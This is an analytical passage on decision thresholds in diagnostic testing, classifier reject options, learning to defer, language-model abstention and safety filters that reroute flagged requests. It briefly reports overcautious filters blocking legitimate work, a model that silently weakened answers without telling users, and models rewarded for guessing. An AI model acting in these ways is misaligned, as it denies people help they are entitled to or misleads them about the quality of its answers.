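A doctor who adjusts the cutoff should test when the probability of disease is between about 1.6% and 71%, instead of between 2.7% and 35% with the cutoff fixed at 1. Most of the change is at the upper end. Take 1,000 patients with a 50% probability of disease. With the cutoff at 1, testing would spare 421 healthy people a needless treatment but miss 79 sick ones, which is much worse than treating everyone. With the cutoff at −0.10, it would spare 230 healthy people and miss nine sick ones. That is a gain of about 150 units over treating everyone, before subtracting 50 for the tests themselves.

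A fixed cutoff can also bias only one of the two thresholds. If a laboratory fixed the cutoff at 1.96, the best choice for patients with a 1.6% probability of disease, its testing threshold would be right. But its test-treatment threshold would be too low, at 17%, and doctors would treat many patients whom they should have tested first.

Parts of this criticism are old. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making*, explained that a doctor can move the cutoff of a graded test to suit the purpose, whether to limit harm to health or to save money. Doubilet (1983), in *A Mathematical Approach to Interpretation and Selection of Diagnostic Tests*, offered a single technique for deciding whether to test, which test to use and where to put the cutoff. Nease, Owens and Sox (1989), in *Threshold Analysis Using Diagnostic Tests with Multiple Results*,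 reported a related result for a scan that can reveal the spread of lung cancer to two places in the chest. Taking both findings into account widened the range of probabilities at which the scan was worth doing. Mungan added to this work by showing that fixing the cutoff of a graded test distorts the standard thresholds in a predictable direction.

### A real graded test

White blood cell counts in newborns show how much of this survives outside a bell curve. Newman and Kohn (2019), in *Multilevel and continuous tests*, use data on 24,326 babies at risk of infection, of whom 90 had bacteria in the blood. In newborns it is a low count that is worrying. Newman and Kohn report the sensitivity and specificity at four cutoffs, and putting these into Pauker and Kassirer's formulas with B = 9, H = 1 and T = 0.05 gives four different middle zones:

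| Counts treated as abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 36% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Under 10,000 | 62% | 95.4% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| Under 15,000 | 80% | 77.2% | 3.7% | 28.1% |
| Under 20,000 | 92% | 47.5% | 6.5% | 36.2% |

A doctor free to choose among the four cutoffs should test when the probability of infection is between 1.7% and 36%, a wider zone than any one cutoff allows. These figures use the values from the shared example, which surely understate the benefit, B, of antibiotics to an infected newborn. A larger B would lower all the thresholds, but choosing the cutoff to fit the baby would still give the widest zone.

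A fixed cutoff also distorts what the doctor concludes after the test. Counts below the cutoff are positive, so a count of 8,000 is positive if the cutoff is 10,000, with a likelihood ratio of 13.4, and negative if the cutoff is 5,000, with a likelihood ratio of 0.64. Newman and Kohn calculate the ratio for counts between 5,000 and 10,000 directly and get 6.4. The figure of 13.4 is so high because more than half of the infected babies with counts under 10,000 had counts under 5,000. For a baby who starts with a 1% probability of infection, a ratio of 13.4 raises the probability to 12%, and a ratio of 6.4 raises it to 6%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the baby gets antibiotics with the first ratio but not with the second.

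The wider zone is hard to establish in practice because it relies on extreme scores, where data are scarcest. The 36.2% threshold in the table depends on seven infected babies with counts of 20,000 or more. With three such babies, the threshold would have been 55%, and with ten, 29%. In the bell-curve example, testing at 71% makes sense only because the best cutoff there misses about one sick patient in 185. If it missed three in 200, testing would do more harm than treating everyone, even if the test were free. A study would need several hundred sick patients to tell those two rates apart with any confidence, and Newman and Kohn's had 90.

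Mungan is right that the standard formulas make a graded test look less useful than it is. The correction at the lower threshold depends on how often healthy people get very abnormal scores, which is usually easy to estimate because studies tend to include many healthy people. Doctors should be more careful at the upper threshold. A doctor who withholds treatment from a patient with a 60% probability of disease because of one very normal score is relying on a miss rate that few studies are large enough to measure.

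## Chow's reject option for classifiers

Chow's machine has already taken its measurement, so its designer only has to decide when the result is clear enough to use.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. An answer with probability m is wrong with probability 1 − m, so its expected cost is 1 − m. The most probable answer is therefore the cheapest one, and it is at least as good as rejection if 1 − m is no more than d. So the classifier should answer only if

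Highest class probability ≥ 1 − d

If a machine computes an 85% probability that a digit is a 4, it should answer "4" when d is 0.2 and reject the digit when d is 0.1.

Chow (1970) calculates the relative cost of a rejection, d, by subtracting the cost of a correct answer from the cost of a rejection, then dividing by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. If a bank pays $10.10 for a misread check, $0.60 for a rejected one and $0.10 for one the machine reads correctly, d is 0.50/10, or 0.05.

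With two classes, let p be the probability of the first. The classifier chooses the first class when p is at least 1 − d, chooses the second when p is at most d, and rejects everything in between. At d = 0.2 it rejects cases with p between 20% and 80%. This band narrows as d rises and vanishes at d = 1/2, because the more probable class is wrong at most half the time, so guessing is never worse than rejecting. With ten digits, the highest probability can be as low as 10%, so rejection can be worthwhile at any d below 0.9.

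### Errors against rejections

Rejection removes errors, but it also removes answers that would have been right. Chow's 1970 paper calculates the exchange for two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves. Take averages of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The rule then rejects any measurement within ½ × ln[(1 − d)/d] of the midpoint, and the results for 1,000 cases are:

| Reject cost d | Rejections | Errors | Error rate among answered cases |
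|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 159 | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 98 | 115 | 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 205 | 77 | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 334 | 45 | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 521 | 18 | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 675 | 7 | 2.1% |

The first 98 rejections remove 44 errors, or nearly one for every two. Going from 521 rejections to 675 removes only 11 errors, or one for every 14. Chow proved that the slope of this curve is always −d. The last cases the rule rejects each have a probability d of being errors, so at that point removing one error takes 1/d rejections.

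The reject cost d limits the chance of error on each answer, so the overall error rate is usually lower. At d = 0.2 the classifier gives some answers that have a 20% chance of being wrong, but most are much safer, and only 6.8% of its answers are errors. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, found a similar limit on the number of rejections. Each rejected case would have had at least a probability d of error if answered, so the reject rate can't exceed the error rate with no reject option, divided by d. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time when it answers every case will reject at most 10% of cases at d = 0.1. The actual number is often far below the limit. For the bell curves at d = 0.2, the limit is 793 rejections and the rule makes 334.

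### Finding the error rate without finding the errors

Chow's most surprising result is that the reject rates alone determine the error rate. The 98 cases that the classifier rejects at d = 0.4 but answers at d = 0.5 must each have an error probability between 0.4 and 0.5. If the classifier answers them, about 45% of the answers, or 44, will be wrong. The next 107 cases have error probabilities between 0.3 and 0.4 and contribute about 37 errors. Carrying on down the rejections column in this way gives a total of about 162 errors, and the exact figure is 159. With narrower steps the sum becomes an integral:

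E(d) = −∫ t dR(t), with t running from 0 to d

Here R(t) is the share of cases the classifier rejects at cost t, and E(d) is the share it gets wrong at cost d. The minus sign is there because R falls as t rises.

Chow wanted this because someone has to look at the original document to find a misread character, whereas the machine can count its own rejections. In 1972 Fukunaga and Kessell showed that the estimate is also more precise than counting errors in a sample of the same size. For the bell curves, counting errors would take at least two and a half times as many cases to match that precision. An error count records only whether each case was right or wrong, but the probability also records how close the case was.

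All this depends on the classifier's probabilities being correct. When Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the bell curves from samples, the error rate calculated from the reject rates was too low. An overconfident classifier rejects too few cases, and the calculation then underestimates its error rate because it treats fewer rejections as a sign of higher accuracy.

### Unequal costs and the perfect test

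Chow's 1957 paper allowed a different loss for each kind of mistake, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. The machine calculates the expected loss of each answer and of rejection, and chooses the option with the lowest.

For a single condition, with p, B and H as before, clearing a case costs pB on average, flagging it costs (1 − p)H, and deferring it to a reviewer costs c. Comparing each answer with deferral gives:

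Clear when p < c/B

Flag when p > 1 − c/H

Defer when p is between the two

If B and H are both 1, the band again runs from d to 1 − d. In general, a band exists only if c is less than BH/(B + H), which is one-half when B and H are both 1.

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give the same two thresholds for a test with 100% sensitivity and specificity and a cost of c. The match is exact because the only cost in Chow's calculation for a deferred case is c, which assumes that the reviewer is always right.

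With B = 9, H = 1 and c = 0.05, the classifier should defer every case with a probability between 0.6% and 95% if the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer is only as accurate as the earlier test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the range is 3.0% to 44.1%. The number of extra cases the wider range sends to review depends on how the probabilities are spread. If one case in ten has the condition and the classifier's scores follow the two bell curves above, the rule for a perfect reviewer defers 714 cases in 1,000 and the rule for the imperfect one defers 345.

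If the reviewer is imperfect, many of the extra deferrals increase the total loss. For 1,000 cases with a 70% probability of the condition, flagging all of them loses 300 units, one for each case without it. Deferring them all loses 50 units for the reviews, the only loss included in Chow's rule. But the reviewer also misses 70 cases at nine units each and wrongly flags 60 at one unit each, so the total loss is 740 units.

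Raising c to cover the reviewer's mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because the cost of those mistakes depends on p. The full expected cost of deferral is

T + p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H

In the example this expression rises from 0.25 when the condition is certainly absent to 0.95 when it is certainly present. Substituting it for c gives Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, but no fixed value of c does. A fixed cost was reasonable for Chow's checks, since a clerk can read almost any digit that a machine finds ambiguous. It is much less reasonable when the reviewer faces the same difficulty as the classifier. Later work on deferral to experts also models the expert's errors.

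### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow assumed that the designer knew how often each class occurs and how its measurements are distributed. In practice the designer estimates both from examples, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In a 1972 experiment by Donald Foley, which Agrawala also reprints, a computer drew ten samples for each of two classes from the same distribution, with 28 features per sample. A straight line separated the classes perfectly, although no classifier could have done better than chance on new samples. A designer who trusted that separation would have built a classifier that estimated no chance of error, so it would have rejected nothing and been wrong half the time.

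In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed using a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images from several sensors.

Separate thresholds for each class can help. Suppose a classifier labels land as forest or crops, and d is 0.2. Its probabilities for crops are accurate, but it is overconfident about forest. When it reports 80% for forest it is right only 65% of the time, and it has to report 92% before it is right 80% of the time. A single threshold of 80% accepts forest labels that are wrong up to 35% of the time. A single threshold of 92% rejects those labels, but also rejects crop labels that are accurate enough to use. Setting 92%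 for forest and 80% for crops avoids both problems. This works as long as a higher reported probability for a class always means a higher true one. No choice of thresholds can correct errors that put the cases in the wrong order.

Another approach avoids estimating the probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that at d = 0.2 the answer is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. The system only has to determine whether p is above 80%, below 20% or in between. They therefore train two ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, one with its cutoff at d and one at 1 − d. If both output yes, the system answers yes. If both output no, it answers no, and if they disagree, it rejects the case. To put a cutoff at 80%, the designer weights a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss during training.

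The method also lets designers use training procedures that can't produce probabilities, some of which did well in the paper's experiments when many of the training labels were wrong. The estimation problem remains, because training still has to find the 80% boundary from a limited number of examples. And because d is built into the training, a designer whose review costs change has to train again, whereas one with good probabilities would only have to move a threshold.

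### Capping errors or rejections

A reject cost can be hard to name, especially when errors injure people and rejections take up staff time. A designer may prefer to limit the error rate among answered cases and reject as few as possible, or to limit the number of rejections and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier ranks cases by their probability of error, answers those below a cutoff and rejects the rest, and only the cutoff differs between the problems. Chow had proved part of this in 1957, showing that his rule makes the fewest errors for any given reject rate.

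So a designer who limits the share of cases sent for review also sets a reject cost. In the bell-curve table, a clinic that can review at most a third of its cases is in effect treating a review as one-fifth as bad as an error. If the clinic disagrees with that ratio, it should change its number of reviewers.

The three kinds of rule agree only until the cases change. Suppose the designer sets each of them to match the row for d = 0.2, and then the cases become harder, so that the averages of the two classes are one standard deviation apart instead of two. If the classifier's probabilities are correct for the new cases, 1,000 of them give:

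| What the designer fixed | Rejections | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reject cost of 0.2 | 783 | 30 |
| At most 334 rejections | 334 | 161 |
| Error rate of at most 6.8% among answered cases | 959 | 3 |

When cases get harder, a limit on the rejection rate keeps the reviewers' workload down but lets errors more than triple. A limit on the error rate makes the classifier reject almost every case. With a fixed cost of rejection, most of the additional hard cases go to the reviewers, and errors fall slightly.

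The solution found by Franc and colleagues uses random choice, which Chow's rule doesn't need. In another of Chow's 1970 examples, 375 of every 1,000 cases fall where two classes overlap, and each has a one-third probability of error. The classifier is certain about the other 625. Chow's rule rejects either all 375 or none. If the reviewers can take only 200, the best policy is to reject 200 of the 375 at random, because the classifier has no information that would justify choosing one of these cases over another. It then makes about 58 errors in 800 answers, compared with 125 in 1,000 if it rejects nothing.

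A limit on total rejections can also affect the two classes unequally. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a method that could reject at most 10% of all cases. Their data on abalone, a shellfish, had 335 positive cases and 3,842 negative ones. The method rejected 30% of the positives and 8% of the negatives, and correctly identified only 46% of the positives it classified. Guan and colleagues instead set a separate 10% limit for each class, and correctly identified 78% of the positives they classified.

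They present this as a way of managing without error costs, but their results suggest that the costs explain most of the difference. The older method had treated a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. When they made a missed positive twice as bad, it also found 78% of the positives, and it rejected about 11% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A designer who sets separate limits doesn't have to name a cost, but the limits still imply one. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also implies a cost, though it uses neither a cost nor a limit on errors or rejections. It learns a threshold for each class from the data, under a condition on how random the rejected region must be.

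### Learning to reject

Recent work, which researchers call learning to reject, extends Chow's rule to classifiers whose mistakes vary in size. The general rule is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the reject cost. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, builds on a method that starts from an imaginary distribution of cases. The designer makes cases on which the model does well more common and the others rarer, with a penalty for moving too far from the real frequencies. The system then rejects the cases that have become much rarer. With the usual penalty, a case's new weight is proportional to

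exp(−expected loss / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A low weight means a high expected loss, so the method rejects the same cases as Chow's rule.

Soen's version reweights cases together with their correct answers. The weight of a case is the average of exp(−loss / λ) over the possible answers, whereas the earlier version used the average loss. Soen proves that with matching thresholds this version rejects fewer cases than Chow's rule.

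Whether that is an improvement depends on which cases it stops rejecting. Suppose one case is sure to lose 0.5 units, and another has a 1% chance of losing 50 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected loss of 0.5, so Chow's rule treats them alike. With λ = 1, the new weight is 0.61 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so the system could reject the first and answer the second, the opposite of what a designer who fears rare disasters would want.

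One of Soen's loss functions is equivalent to passing rejected cases to a second model that outputs the true probabilities, and adding a penalty for whatever uncertainty remains. This second model can still be wrong when the case itself is ambiguous, which makes it more realistic than Chow's perfect reviewer, though still better than any real one.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule rejects a case when two or more known classes could easily have produced it, which engineers call ambiguity rejection. The rule doesn't perform novelty rejection, which means rejecting a case that no known class is likely to have produced, such as a letter given to a machine built to read digits.

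Chow's rule can accept a measurement that fits neither class. For the bell curves with averages of 0 and 2, the rule at d = 0.1 rejects measurements between about −0.1 and 2.1. A measurement of 12 is ten standard deviations above the higher average, and neither class would ever produce it in practice. Someone has probably mistyped a number, or the instrument is broken. But the higher class is about 3.6 billion times as likely as the lower one to produce a 12, so the classifier assigns it to the higher class with almost complete certainty. This happens because Bayes's theorem compares only the listed classes, and their probabilities have to add up to one however badly they all fit.

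Unfamiliar cases also make it unreliable to calculate the error rate from the reject rates. Cases like the 12 get confident answers, so as more of them arrive, the reject rate falls and so does the calculated error rate, while the true error rate rises.

The usual remedy is a second check on how often the known classes, taken together, produce such a measurement. In the example, the designer could reject anything below −3 or above 5. This rule would exclude the measurement of 12 and only about one ordinary case in 740. The check has to be separate from Chow's threshold, because lowering d widens the reject band around the midpoint, and the band would have to be enormous to reach 12.

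The second check finds only cases whose measurements are unusual. Suppose a new condition appears whose measurements average 3, with the same standard deviation of 1. Of 1,000 such cases, the classifier at d = 0.1 rejects 183 as ambiguous and the second check rejects 23 as unfamiliar. The other 794 are assigned to the higher class, each with a reported probability above 90%. Making either check stricter would catch more of them but would also reject many ordinary cases of the higher class. To separate the new condition from the higher class, the designer would need to measure something else on which the two differ.

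## Abstention by language models and request filters

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, faces Chow's choice with every factual question, because it can answer or say that it doesn't know. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests produces models that guess.

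### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should come with a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t leaves q − t, so answering pays only when q is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, answering averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 4 points less, so d is one-quarter.

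The team's 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the choice of t can matter. Two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. The last three columns give the models' scores under the formula, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
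|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16 | −5 | −46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21 | −56 | −210 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

A model can adjust to a target stated in the prompt, as students do when an exam's instructions mention a penalty for guessing. Stating the target also avoids arguments over how bad an error really is, since a test can use any stated target. But people who use chatbots rarely specify one, and a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit is much worse than a wrong guess at an acronym. In ordinary use, even a model that follows stated targets perfectly would still have to work out the right one.

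### Do models follow the target?

For the *Nature* paper, the researchers also gave four leading models of the time the same 4,326 questions along with the scoring rule. The models abstained more as t rose, but not enough. At t = 0.5 all four scored above zero, from 0.14 points per question for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

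The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This raised Gemini's score at t = 0.5 from 0.46 to 0.55. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, the same method cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have dropped it.

Newer models still differ a great deal in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which together with its published hallucination rate implies that it gets about 59% right and under 5% wrong. Fable is the better choice when t is below about 35%, and Gemini when t is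 higher.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With only the scoring rule in the prompt and a target of t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher target made the models abstain slightly less. On 40% of the questions, one version made decisions that no fixed estimate of its own accuracy could justify, such as declining a question at one target and answering it at a higher one.

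The models might have been responding to the target but misjudging their chances of being correct. To check, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They still almost entirely ignored the target, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following the rule exactly. Training helped only partly. One model, trained on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Also asking it to reply in a few words raised its answer rate at a target of 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

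An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept the answer only if the probability was above t. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4%. At 0.5 this method scored about 18 points per 100 questions, against 5 for the "I abstain" line, but at 0.75 the two were nearly level. When the conversion was fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, the method could do worse than never answering, as Chow's rule can when its probabilities are wrong. Moon's models were much smaller than the leading ones, which did at least abstain more at higher targets.

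### How good is the models' confidence?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

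*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models that answer questions by searching for evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%. When the evidence was easy to find, it gave 123 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. Many of the questions were deliberately odd, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary work.

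A user with a target of 0.9 who took those figures at face value would accept all 123 answers. About 102 would be right and 21 wrong, and with 9 points lost per error the total would be −87. Correcting the confidence to 83% makes it match the overall accuracy, but since nearly all the answers have about the same confidence, the user can only accept almost all of them or almost none. At a target of 0.75, the best choice is to accept them, which gains 39 points.

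Stated confidence can also be useful when it is too high or too low, as long as it ranks cases well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a stronger version of GPT-5.6 Sol pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The area under the curve was 0.714, so a conjecture it settled had a higher stated probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. A mathematician with money for only 20 attempts could use that ranking to choose them without trusting the probabilities themselves.

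Improving abstention probably requires making models' confidence more accurate, because models don't seem to have better internal information about whether they are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.59, where chance is 0.5, and its predictions didn't help predict abstention once the researchers accounted for the model's confidence. Other internal activity did help predict abstention, so confidence isn't the only influence on the decision.

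### Learning to defer

Chow's reject cost is the same for every case, which is reasonable if the person or system that receives the rejected cases is always right. Usually the receiver also makes mistakes, and makes more on some kinds of case than on others. Researchers call the problem of deciding which cases to pass on "learning to defer".

Suppose an error costs 1 and a review costs c. For a given case, the model's best answer is right with probability q and the reviewer would be right with probability r. Answering costs 1 − q on average, and deferring costs c + (1 − r). So the best rule is to defer when

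q < r − c

If r is always 1, this is Chow's rule with d = c. Otherwise the cutoff changes with r, and no fixed band of q gives the right decisions. When misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, the system compares expected losses instead.

A hospital might use a model to read scans and let it defer to a radiologist, counting each deferral as 0.05 of an error. If the radiologist is right on 98% of routine scans and 70% of scans showing a rare condition, the model should answer a routine scan only if it is at least 93% sure, but a rare one if it is at least 65% sure. It should therefore defer a routine scan when it is 90% sure and answer a rare one when it is 70% sure.

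Now let 1,000 scans be half routine and half rare, with the model 80% sure of each and right about that:

| Policy | Errors | Reviews | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Chow's rule with d = 0.05 | 160 | 1,000 | 210 |
| Defer only the routine scans | 110 | 500 | 135 |

Chow's rule defers every scan and does worse than the model alone. The better policy sends the radiologist the cases she is good at.

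To use the rule, a designer has to estimate r for each kind of case from a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases where someone later established the truth. If the reviewer sees only the cases the model refers to her, the hospital learns nothing new about her accuracy on the rest, so it also needs to send her a random sample of those. Her accuracy may fall if the model sends her more cases than she can handle.

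### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

Developers also have to decide which requests a model should answer, because some users want help with something dangerous. The simplest filter refuses any request that looks too risky. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Claude Mythos 5. When its filters flagged a request, for example one about biology or hacking, the system instead passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's advice that Opus should still give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that the filters block. According to Anthropic's help page, users can turn off the switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

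A radiologist receives a deferred scan because she is more likely to read it correctly. Opus receives a flagged request because its help would do less damage in the wrong hands. Let q now be the probability that the request is dangerous, and take the cost of refusing a harmless request as 1. Suppose that a weaker answer to a harmless request costs 0.1, that Fable's help with a dangerous request does 100 units of harm, and that Opus's help does 10. The expected losses are:

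Answer with Fable: 100q

Pass to Opus: 10q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

Refuse: 1 − q

Fable should answer when q is below 0.11%, Opus when q is between 0.11% and 8.3%, and neither when q is higher. If no weaker model is available, the filter should refuse every request with q above 1%. Rerouting therefore gives a useful answer to many people whom the simple filter would turn away, but it gives a weaker answer to people whose requests have q between 0.11% and 1%, which Fable would otherwise have answered. A filter that reroutes should flag more requests than one that refuses, because each false alarm does less harm.

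The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic as saying that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. How many harmless sessions the filters flag for each dangerous one they catch depends on how many sessions are really dangerous, which is hard to know. The table gives this number, assuming that the filters catch every dangerous session.

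| Dangerous sessions per million | If filters flag 5% | If filters flag 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 |
| 100 | 499 | 99 |
| 10 | 4,999 | 999 |

If one session in 10,000 is dangerous and filters flag 5% of sessions, the filters are worth having only if catching a dangerous session does at least 499 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Justifying the cutoff requires an even higher ratio, because the least suspicious sessions it flags are less likely to be dangerous than the average flagged session. A ratio of several hundred is easy to defend when the danger is help with a biological weapon and a false alarm means a somewhat worse answer, but harder to defend for requests whose danger is in dispute.

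The effect of the filters also varies widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters sent some test questions to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. For people whose work resembles what the filters look for, the effect of false alarms is closer to losing the model altogether. Silicon Canals reports that an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the company had made the safeguards too strict and said it was working to reduce false alarms in biology. Loosening the cutoff would also let more dangerous requests through, so avoiding that requires better classifiers.

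The harm a false alarm does also depends on whether the user knows about it. At launch, Fable 5 weakened its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) traced this policy to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. After protests from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologized for "the wrong trade-off" and made these fallbacks visible too, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. Without one, the user may rely on a bad answer, and everyone else has reason to doubt good ones, so the harm spreads well beyond the sessions the filter flags. But a notice also informs people who are testing the filter's limits.

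The benefit of rerouting shrinks when the main model is less dangerous. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in those fields. In the example above, if the main model's help did 20 units of harm instead of 100, the probability at which rerouting becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.11% to 1%.

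## What further information is worth

The testing thresholds determine whether a doctor should order a particular test. Decision theorists also use a more general measure, the expected value of information, which is how much someone facing a choice would gain on average by learning something first. It applies to a blood test, a clinical trial or any other source of evidence, and a decision-maker can compare it with the cost of the evidence.

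### Perfect information

Suppose a doctor could find out for certain whether a patient has the disease. She would treat sick patients, who gain B, and send healthy ones home, so her average gain would be pB. Without the information she has to do the same thing in both cases. Below the action threshold she sends the patient home, which is worth zero, so certainty would be worth pB to her. Above the threshold she treats, which is worth pB − (1 − p)H, so certainty would add (1 − p)H. Therefore:

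Expected value of perfect information = the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H

Perfect information is worth the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H, where p is the probability of disease, B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. The first amount is the average benefit that sick patients miss if nobody is treated, and the second is the average harm to healthy patients if everybody is. The value rises with p up to the action threshold, H/(B + H), where the two amounts are equal, and then falls. Its peak is BH/(B + H).

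With B = 9 and H = 1, the value of certainty peaks at 0.9, when the probability of disease is 10%. At 50% the doctor is much less sure whether the patient is sick, but certainty is worth only 0.5, because treatment is clearly the better choice and knowing the diagnosis would only spare healthy patients a small harm. Information is worth most to someone who is undecided about what to do, even if they are fairly sure of the facts.

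No test can be worth more than perfect information, so a doctor can rule out some tests without knowing how accurate they are. When the probability of disease is 2%, perfect information is worth 0.18. If the unit is a month of healthy life, that is about five days, so a test is not worth doing if the patient loses more healthy life than that by having it.

### An imperfect test

The gain from a real test, before subtracting its cost, is the expected value of sample information. It is the value of treating only the patients who test positive, minus the value of the better choice without the test:

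p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − the larger of 0 and pB − (1 − p)H

If the expected loss on healthy patients exceeds the expected gain from sick ones, the doctor would do better to ignore the result, and the information is worth zero. At p = 10%, the example test (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.8) gains 0.81 from sick patients and loses 0.18 on healthy ones, so the information is worth 0.63, or 0.58 after subtracting the test's cost, T = 0.05. At p = 5%, the gain is 0.405 and the loss 0.19, so the information is worth 0.215, or 0.165 after the cost.

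| Probability of disease | Perfect information | The test's information | After subtracting T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3.0% | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 44.1% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |

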